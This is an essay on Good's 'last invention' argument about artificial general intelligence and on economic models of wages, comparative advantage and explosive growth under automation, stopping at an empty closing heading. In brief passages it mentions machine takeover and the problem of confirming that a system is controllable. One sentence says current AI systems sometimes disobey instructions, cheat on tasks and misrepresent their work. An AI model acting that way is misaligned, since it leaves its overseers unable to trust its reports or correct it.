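# Would artificial general intelligence make human invention and problem-solving unnecessary?

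## The claim that general AI would be the last invention people need to make

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is an AI system that can do all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it, including designing further AI. Nobody has built one. Such a system could by definition do the work of inventors, engineers and scientists, so some writers conclude that people would no longer need to invent anything. In the best-known version of this argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first machine far more intelligent than people would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

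### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good infers that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and concludes that people would then not need to invent anything else.

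For one better machine to lead to an intelligence explosion, the improvement must repeat, which Good does not spell out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a first system that builds a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than the one before. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though they use the term differently. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord also includes cases where people still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

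The looser usage has an advantage here because it separates the loop from the explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the premises establish only that a better machine could design another, not how much better the next one would be or how long it would take to arrive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list several things that could slow the loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up computing capacity, training data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more. They think the loop could overcome all this, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and much of the case rests on economic growth models.

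Good said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand over every problem of science and technology to machines and stop working, with either Utopia or the extermination of humanity to follow. He thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". People who quote the 1965 passage often drop the condition. The entry in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the sentence at "make", before the condition, and Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people almost always omit the rest of the sentence. The conclusions of Good's 1965 paper also repeat the claim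 about the last invention without the condition.

Omitting the condition changes the argument, because the claim would then also cover a machine that nobody can control. Such a machine would leave people with a new and very hard problem and no reliable help in solving it. Even if a docile machine told people how to control it, they would still have to check that the instructions were trustworthy and then carry them out. For that they would need some reason, other than the machine's own statements, to believe that it is docile.

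In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that the condition could hold, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Good later came close to this view. The 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

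In the 1965 paper, Good put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine being built within the twentieth century at better than even. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978 and predicted that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". The century ended without such a machine, which suggests that Good underestimated how hard the engineering was. The missed date doesn't affect the argument, which is about what would follow if someone succeeded.

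### Matching people and surpassing them

Good's ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people, whereas a general AI may only match them. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied, without giving a calculation, that an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for twice the cost.

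A better reply to Bowden is that software can be copied. A person takes two decades to raise and educate, while a trained AI system can run in as many copies as the available computing capacity (in practice mostly specialised chips in data centres) allows. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's hardware could match, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* The company's systems handled roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. One method of converting tokens into workers assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. Another is based on how many tokens the model used on software tasks of known length, and gives between 2.4 million and 24 million.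 Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only for tasks that the systems could already do.

Chan and colleagues make the same calculation for AI research. They divide about 10 trillion tokens a day by the roughly 500,000 a model uses to do a researcher's daily work, and get the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than present ones, and nobody knows whether that is true.

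Vinge called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and thought it a poor guide to the "strong" kind. A dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, might still never reach a human insight. The comparison is a good argument that speed can't replace understanding, but it has less force against general AI. A system that matches the best human researchers already has their insight, and a million copies of it could do at least much of what a scientific community of that size would do, in less time, including AI research. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly starts the argument with human-level systems that can develop more capable ones, whereas Good started with a machine already above the human level.

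So copying an AI that only matches human ability could achieve much of what an AI that surpasses it could, but not all. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers duplicate one another's work, that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many of them there are. Ord uses the term "labour explosion" for what many of the models describe, in which AI becomes cheaper to run and therefore more plentiful. An intelligence explosion would need systems that get better at thinking, which those models leave out.

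### From "can" to "need not"

Even if a general AI could do any intellectual task, people might still need to do some of them, because compute is finite and the AI could not do every task at once. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers are about a hundredth of the world's working population or less. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about thirteenfold a year, so the same chips do far more work each year. But cheaper AI also makes more problems worth giving to it, so people may have reason to solve some problems themselves while the AI's time is better used elsewhere.

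A second difficulty is that Good uses the word "need" in several senses. In 1959 he wrote that people would no longer need to work. In 1965 he wrote that they would no longer need to invent, and he mentioned the possibility that the whole human race "will become redundant".

A power company wants a battery that can store a day's solar electricity cheaply. It gives the job to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without being told each one. The agent reads the literature, proposes a chemistry, sends instructions to a robotic laboratory, studies the measurements and revises the recipe. If it produces a working battery without a person supplying any of the thinking, then human invention was unnecessary in the sense of **ability**, meaning that the machine can do it. Machines may never reach this point in every field. An editor's note after Good's 1962 chapter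 suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems, because they can take clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

In terms of **economic worth**, human invention becomes unnecessary only when no person is worth paying to do it. The company might still hire a battery chemist who is slower than the agent at every part of the job if compute is expensive and an hour of the agent's time would earn more in drug design.

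The battery has passed every test the agent designed, but once it is installed in people's houses, it might still catch fire in its third summer if those tests measured the wrong thing. Someone may need to repair it, or to work out why a later version of the same design is dangerous. People are unnecessary for **checking and understanding** if nobody needs to examine the result or know why it works. That requires the machine's own checks to be so good that a human check would add nothing, and someone must have grounds for believing that they are.

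Laboratory tests can't settle other questions about the battery, such as whether the town should build a power line instead, or who is answerable if a house burns down. They also can't settle whether neighbours should bear a slightly higher risk of fire, which a cheaper design might carry, to save shareholders money. A general AI could offer a view on all of these questions. People are unnecessary in the sense of **authority** if no person needs to decide on the battery or answer for it. Whether anyone should let a machine's view settle such questions is a matter for ethics and law.

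None of these senses implies the others. A firm can dismiss its chemists because an agent is cheap, even if the agent designs worse batteries. A ministry can let a system approve batteries that the system is not competent to judge. A machine may be better than every chemist while the law still requires an engineer's signature. Good's premises concern ability. His argument involves checking and authority only through its condition that the machine be docile, which people leave out when they quote it.

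### Evidence about a machine nobody has built

By December 2026 AI systems were doing much of the technical work inside the companies that build them. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. In March 2024 the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later it could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. But AI systems of this generation sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. According to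 Anthropic, the largest remaining gap is in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. A general AI, as defined above, would not have such gaps.

Beliefs about general AI therefore rest on inference from something else. Economists can use a model to work out what would happen to wages or growth if machines did every task, and to identify the assumption the answer depends on, but not to establish whether that assumption will hold. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked the relevant growth models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Controlled experiments measure how particular systems perform on particular tasks, usually ones with a clear score. Later systems will probably be able to repeat a success, while a failure may last only until the next release. A case report of a discovery shows that such a discovery is possible,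 but hardly anything about how often it happens, since failed attempts seldom get written up. Company records cover months of real work but favour whatever is easy to count, and Anthropic warns that its figures for lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Surveys collect the expectations of people who know the field, but Good knew it too when he guessed 1978. Current law determines who must make decisions and who is accountable for them, but legislatures can change it. Philosophical arguments can apply to a machine of any ability, because they need not start from what current systems do, but a reader who rejects a premise has no experiment to test it with.

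## Economic models of work: would human problem-solving still be worth paying for?

The power company that wants a battery might keep its slower chemist because the agent's time would earn more in drug design. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. David Ricardo used it in the early nineteenth century to explain why a country gains from trade even with a neighbour that produces everything with less labour. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost, the value of the best other thing it could have done, is lower than other producers'.

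### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith applies the principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment and $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Smith says only that anything else she could do would be worth much less, so suppose that an hour of her engineering is worth $50. With the AI in the clinic and the doctor in engineering, they produce $1,050 together. If they swap, they produce $2,200. The doctor keeps her patients, even though the AI would produce five times as much value treating them, because each hour it spent on them would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

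The result depends on compute being scarce. With a second unit of compute, the AI could do both jobs, and the doctor would have to find another way to contribute. Smith answers that plentiful AI makes society richer and that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI keeps rising however much compute there is.

Even if he is right about that, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what the task pays. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that the principle is compatible with wages too low to buy food. In an economy with only human workers, starvation wages would shrink the workforce until pay recovered. Machines that need only energy can work for less than people need to live on, so pay would not have to recover. The essay's guess is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within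 20 years, and two in three within a century.

Smith concedes much of this. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human care they needed became worth more in other uses. Data centres could outbid people for energy and land in the same way, so he favours laws limiting how much of either they can use. His case for well-paid human work depends on some limit on AI that does not also apply to people.

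The principle also assumes that a firm can hand over each task separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that when it can't, the firm may give AI a step at which people hold the comparative advantage, because AI also does the neighbouring steps and breaking the chain would cost more. An engineer who is relatively good at choosing materials could lose that work because AI does the calculations before and after it.

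### What a person saves in compute

To find out what people would earn, economists need a model in which the supply of compute grows. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, provides one. For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute that goes into the work, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human labour. If an hour of battery chemistry has an α of 10, then 30 units of compute and two hours of a chemist's time add up to five hours' worth of chemistry. Where α is infinite, no amount of compute will do. Restrepo defines general AI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He also assumes that the total supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

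He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work, according to its importance for growth. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples are producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, security, decision-making and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount, at a moderate price, while output keeps growing. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of courts and possibly academic economics as examples. He calls the lists illustrative, but they put two kinds of inventive work in different categories, with science as bottleneck work and design as supplementary.

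Suppose only people ran the electricity grid. Their number is fixed while the compute used elsewhere keeps growing, so their work becomes scarcer relative to everything it supports, and the price of an extra hour of it keeps rising. The compute needed to replace that hour has a finite cost, so the price eventually exceeds it and firms switch to compute. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so machines end up doing at least part of the work in each. The price of supplementary work need not rise this way, so people may keep doing some of it permanently.

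This is also Restrepo's reply to the argument from comparative advantage. If people specialised in some bottlenecks and machines in the rest, output would grow only in the machines' share, while economic growth requires both to increase. He adds that Ricardo's theory does not require everyone to specialise. In the original example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a country much larger than its partner makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices. In the long run, general AI plays the role of the large country. People can still concentrate on the work where they save the most compute, but the machines' costs determine the price of that work.

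Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, an hour of human work is worth the compute it frees for other uses. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is all human work measured in the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. In most models of today's economy, labour and machines multiply each other, so that more machines make each worker more productive. Here they only add up. Building another data centre does nothing for what the chemist contributes.

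Her wage is therefore A times the compute needed to replace her at whichever of her tasks requires the most. People in supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this, because at any higher wage firms would use compute instead. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and AI in teams, similarly finds that a worker with exactly the AI's capabilities is worth the cost of one machine. In one of its simulations, people who are good at coordinating others keep their jobs in teams of AI systems after people valued for their own output have left employment, but both groups' wages fall.

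The task that needs the most compute may be physical rather than intellectual. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that seeing and moving, which people find effortless, take machines a great deal of computation, while mathematics and logic take relatively little. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this difference into Restrepo's equations. People can then keep physical bottleneck work for a long time, but they keep it permanently only if no amount of compute is enough to automate it or compute stops growing. On those assumptions, a firm might pay a battery chemist more for handling awkward equipment than for having ideas, which would be worse for human invention than the wage cap alone.

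### The share of income that goes to work

Restrepo's formula also puts an upper bound on the labour share, the part of national income that is paid for human work. The bound is H/(Q + H), where H is human work and Q is machine work, both measured in units of compute. If humans and machines each supply 1,000 units, labour gets at most half of all income. If machines supply 1,000,000 units and humans still supply 1,000, labour gets at most 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%. Output is then about 500 times as large as in the first case, but total wages are the same if each unit of compute still adds the same amount.

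Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so eight billion people come to roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. The world's AI chips supplied about 10²² in 2025, according to an estimate in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles about every ten months. If total compute kept growing at that pace, machines would match all human brains in some eight to seventeen years, and the bound would then be 50%. This assumes AI software as efficient as the brain, and it would take longer with less efficient software.

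In the basic model, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates, until compute is no longer the scarce input, and then settles at A. Smith is therefore right that using AI never becomes free, but the model doesn't support Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of compute rises without limit. Wages also settle, though they can keep growing if technology improves, as it does in Restrepo's extension of the model to science. Either way, the labour share goes to zero.

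### Whether wages rise or fall

Even with a cap on wages, Restrepo proves that total wages are at least as high after general AI arrives as before. Suppose 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people used to. They would produce output worth 1% of the old wage bill. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their pay, or 1% of the new wage bill. If the zone gained more than the rest lost, the move would raise total output, so it would already have happened in a competitive market. The new wage bill therefore can't be smaller than the old one.

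The proof covers total pay, not any particular person's. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People who set up a real zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for fields, electricity and workshops. Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails for wages, but he thinks the possible loss is limited, in part because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and land. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and similar resources would still rise. But that gain could go to landowners, and a tenant who lives on a wage could end up poorer.

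Trammell and Korinek review the wider literature and find that wages could rise or fall. In nearly every model they examine where machines can replace labour in production, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but a tiny share of an enormous output may still be a good wage. Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If it is below one, a shortage of people limits growth that comes from machines alone. If it is above one, machines can drive growth by themselves, and if it is infinite, they are perfect substitutes for people. The table shows what happens to wages in the long run in each case if technical progress improves only the machines.

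| | No fixed natural resource | Output also needs a fixed resource, such as land |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people imperfectly | Wages rise rapidly | Wages may rise or fall |
| Machines replace people perfectly | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |

When machines are imperfect replacements for people, having many machines makes whatever people do differently more valuable. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as natives leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up, while immigrants with different skills raise natives' total pay. A fixed resource such as land works against this, because each additional worker, human or robot, leaves less land per worker.

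That last effect is weak at present. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and at that share, wages fall in Trammell and Korinek's formula only if the elasticity of substitution is above about 20, which means machines would have to be nearly exact replacements for people. General AI in the strict sense might be. According to Epoch AI's essay, technical progress should hold wages up for many years after general AI arrives, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by around 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

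Wages can also fall without any fixed resource, if workers end up with less equipment. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which some capital is robots that work alone and the rest is tools for human workers. When robots improve, investors move capital into them until robots and tools earn the same return, which leaves each worker with fewer tools. If tools account for a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only if labour's productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots' efficiency.

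This shows another limit of Restrepo's guarantee. His starting economy has no compute, and his model includes no other kind of equipment. Read strictly, the theorem guarantees only that wages won't fall below what people would earn without machines, which is far less than today's workers earn with them.

### The transition

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how far wages might fall. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them and assume that machines can do more of them each year. All tasks are essential, so more of one makes up poorly for less of another. At first automation raises wages, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do while machines supply the rest in abundance. But as fewer of those tasks remain, people crowd into them. Eventually some people have to take work that machines also do, and everyone's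 wage then equals the return on a machine.

Wages can therefore collapse before machines can do everything. In one illustration, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the amount of each is fixed, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%, ending at the level people would earn in the same model without automation. The collapse is therefore consistent with Restrepo's guarantee.

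Korinek and Suh also let capital accumulate and simulate four scenarios:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages nearly keep pace.
- Machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth settles at 18% a year.
- Machines can do every task after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
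- Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

In a variation on the 20-year scenario, a government slows automation from about the fourteenth year to keep wages growing. This works, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all the output that full automation would have allowed.

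Trammell and Korinek think the initial rise in wages is a robust result, but they don't think the same of the low final level. Versions of the model that imply very different wages after full automation fit today's data equally well. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. The simulations show that automation can lower wages by speeding up the process that has raised them for two centuries, but they are a poor guide to how far wages would fall.

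Restrepo focuses more on what holds automation back. If the constraint is compute, AI that can do a job already exists, but firms wait until there is enough compute to make using it worthwhile, so adjustment is gradual. Total wages rise throughout. A profession's pay may fall for a while as its members move to other tasks, but it never drops suddenly. If the constraint is algorithms, compute is plentiful and firms adopt each new ability as soon as researchers discover it. Battery chemists might earn a large premium while AI still can't do one step of their work, then lose it as soon as an algorithm can.

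*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models a firm that gives a task to AI only if compute plus human review and correction costs no more than having a person do the job. If a person costs $50 for an hour's task, and checking the AI's version takes 12 minutes at the same wage, the firm can spend up to $40 on compute. When compute gets more expensive, people keep more tasks. As long as someone has to check the AI's output, automated tasks still include some paid human work.

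Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks like the algorithm-limited case, with AI abilities advancing in leaps and electricians on data-centre projects earning large premiums. But the shortage of AI chips suggests that compute is also a limit. Restrepo expects that a real transition could mix the two cases.

### Work that people want from people

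All this assumes that compute can replace any kind of work. One objection is that some customers want a person, but Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Such a system might be too expensive to be practical, but that would only mean that α is high, and the model would still hold.

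The reply works when customers want the result a therapist achieves, but not when they are paying for a person to do the work. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but more powerful motorcycles will never replace a sprint final. For work of this kind, α really is infinite. Trammell and Korinek say such demand may last in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. They also note that people still spend substantial sums on horses and sailboats, long after engines made both unnecessary for transport.

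If customers always spent a fixed share of their income on human work, the labour share would not fall to zero. Trammell and Korinek show that a constant labour share alongside rapid growth is technically possible, but they set the case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution in the production of consumer goods to be exactly one. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the more pessimistic point that no law of economics ensures there will be as many jobs as people who want them. Its example is horses, which people keep in far smaller numbers than before the car.

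Governments could create this demand by reserving work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, but they doubt that all of them would last. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, for example, it would become hard to defend leaving verdicts to people.

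Demand for human-made work gives inventors little protection. People who buy a novel or a concert ticket may care who made the work, but a household that buys a battery wants stored electricity, and a patient wants a cure. Human inventors might find an audience, as chess players do, but few could earn a living that way.

### Who owns the compute

In the economy where machines supply 1,000,000 units and people 1,000, about 99.9% of income goes to whoever owns the machines. How this affects everyone else depends on who the owners are. Lichtenberg quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who warns that AI could concentrate wealth further. Fink says the top 1% of American households already hold more wealth than the bottom 90%, and 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets.

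Restrepo mentions two remedies. Governments could redistribute the gains through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out its returns. The sums would be modest relative to output. In the example, a 1% levy on income from compute would raise ten times everyone's combined wages, provided it did not slow investment. This is why Epoch AI separates wages from welfare. People whose work is worth less than their food could still live well on dividends, public payments or charity, but they would depend on investments they may not have or on others' decisions. Even this assumes that the owners are human, and Smith worries that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own the means of production themselves.

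## Economic models of research: what happens when machines produce the ideas

Restrepo lists advancing science among the bottlenecks, the work that must expand for output to keep growing. It differs from the other bottlenecks because its results last. An hour spent running the electricity grid keeps the lights on for an hour, but a better way to run it, once found, can be used on every grid from then on. Growth economists therefore model research with a separate equation.

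### How ideas produce growth

In a common version of that equation,

growth rate of A = R/A^β,

where A is the level of productivity that the existing stock of ideas makes possible, R is research effort in suitable units, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value equivalent to β = 3, which they take from earlier research. At that value, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much effort to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Research effort that grows by 3% a year therefore sustains only 1% growth in ideas.

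If people do the research, research effort can grow faster than the population only while the share of people doing research rises. Once that share stops rising, progress depends on population growth, and it slows if the population stops growing. Machines could remove this limit, because a society can build more of them as it gets richer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as automation that takes over one task after another, both in making goods and in producing ideas. They found that tasks left to people may hold growth back, but that growth can become explosive if machines take over all the tasks in both.

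"Explosive" here means the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose machines do all the work, people reinvest 20% of output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. If each machine's yearly output is worth 40% of what the machine cost, the stock of machines grows by 3% a year (20% of 40% is 8%, minus the 5% that wear out). When better ideas double a machine's output, the growth rate rises to 11%, and after another doubling it rises to 27%. Since the machines also do the research, having more of them brings the next doubling sooner.

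Restrepo's extension of his model to science shows that full automation need not lead to explosive growth. He takes the growth rate of compute as given, rather than letting it rise as society gets richer. In the long run, technology grows at compute's growth rate divided by β, and output grows at the sum of the compute and technology growth rates. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology grows by 10% a year and output by 40%. Those rates are far above historical ones, but they stay constant. Growth would explode only if the growth of compute accelerated.

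In the same model, human scientists' effort adds to that of the machines, just as other human work does in Restrepo's account of wages. With β at 3, if people and machines each supply 1,000 units of research effort, the long-run stock of ideas would be about 21% smaller without the people. If machines supply 1,000,000 units and people still supply 1,000, human research would still be useful, but the stock would be only 0.03% smaller without it.

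### When one task stays with people

All of this assumes that machines can do every task. Suppose instead that production takes ten equally important tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so that more of one makes up poorly for less of another. Total output is then

Y = 10/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀),

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts of each task. If every amount is 1, output is 1. Now let machines do ten times as much of nine tasks, while people do the same amount of the tenth as before. Output rises to 5.3. With a hundred times as much of the nine, it rises to 9.2, and with an unlimited amount it reaches 10 and stops. Only more of the tenth task can raise it any further. Economists call such a task a weak link.

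The tenfold limit assumes that nobody who used to do the other nine tasks moves to the tenth. If people originally divided their time equally among the ten tasks and now spend all of it on the last one, they do ten times as much of it, and the limit on output rises to a hundredfold increase. Machines still can't raise output beyond that, however good they become at the other nine tasks.

If the tasks that become unlimited account for a share s of all spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of

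(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

provided that the amount of all other work stays the same. In the example, s is 0.9 and the exponent is 1, which gives ten. At an elasticity of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the same nine unlimited tasks raise output only 2.7-fold. As the elasticity approaches one, the limit disappears.

Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is below one. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted more of their spending to it as it got cheaper. Charles Jones's explanation, in his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that computers can invert a matrix very quickly,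 but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones's slides for a talk of the same title put the gain from unlimited software at 2% of income, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. That figure assumes an elasticity of 0.5; at 0.3, the gain is about 0.9%. Even if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, or 50% at 0.5.

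These calculations cover a single improvement to the tasks that software and cognitive workers do today, and leave out anything the improved software might later discover. Some low forecasts of AI's economic effect also leave this out. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by at most 0.9% in ten years. They note that he sets aside the possibility that AI changes science itself, because he thinks it unlikely within that time.

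### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti include discovery by building a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They base the model's numbers on American economic history, so they first had to measure how much past automation contributed to productivity growth, which is the growth in output that added equipment and labour don't explain.

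Government accounts cover output, labour and capital, but not which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has always needed and to estimate how automated each one was at different dates. By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. From all this, they infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

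They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, but further progress on those tasks would have mattered less and less because people remained slow at everything else. People invented the machines, so the contribution of human inventors was not limited to the other 13%.

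The result depends on using ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true rate was half the estimate, the machines' advantage shrinks to about 0.1 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case. The result also depends on the choice of elasticity, since the loss falls to 57% at 0.1 instead of 0.3.

Their first simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless a fixed share of essential tasks must always stay with people. Infinite income is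 impossible in a real economy, and physical limits missing from the model would constrain growth before then. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly faster growth in both simulations.

Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do everything, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, or people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But in the simulation based on historical patterns, the three versions are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. If that simulation is right, most people now alive will not live long enough to learn from growth statistics whether the economy needs people permanently.

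The version in which people's share shrinks towards zero has a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation in one number. Growth settles at a steady rate if that number is below one and explodes if it is above one. The number is 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer industry. In their approximate formula, the number reaches one if machines take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. Their measured rate is 1.7%, but it relies on a chatbot's estimates, which can't be precise enough to distinguish it from 1.75%. An explosion that only just passed the tipping point would still build up slowly.

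### Research that speeds up research

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so an advance in AI counts the same as an advance in farming. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that affect one another. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field directly helps another, as when better software helps engineers design chips and better chips speed up software research. In the economic loop, higher output raises income, which pays for more research.

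Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all software research, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the research they get done on the same chips. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, because the systems now work twice as fast, and the third takes just under seven. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead needed three times as much work as the last, the first three would take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down.

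The economic loop can reverse that second result. If each doubling of software quality also made society rich enough to double the number of chips, research effort would quadruple each time. Each doubling would take three-quarters as long as the last, even if it needed three times as much work.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. The simulation therefore shows that explosive growth needs little automation outside software, provided that AI can take over all software research.

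### How much AI can speed up one field

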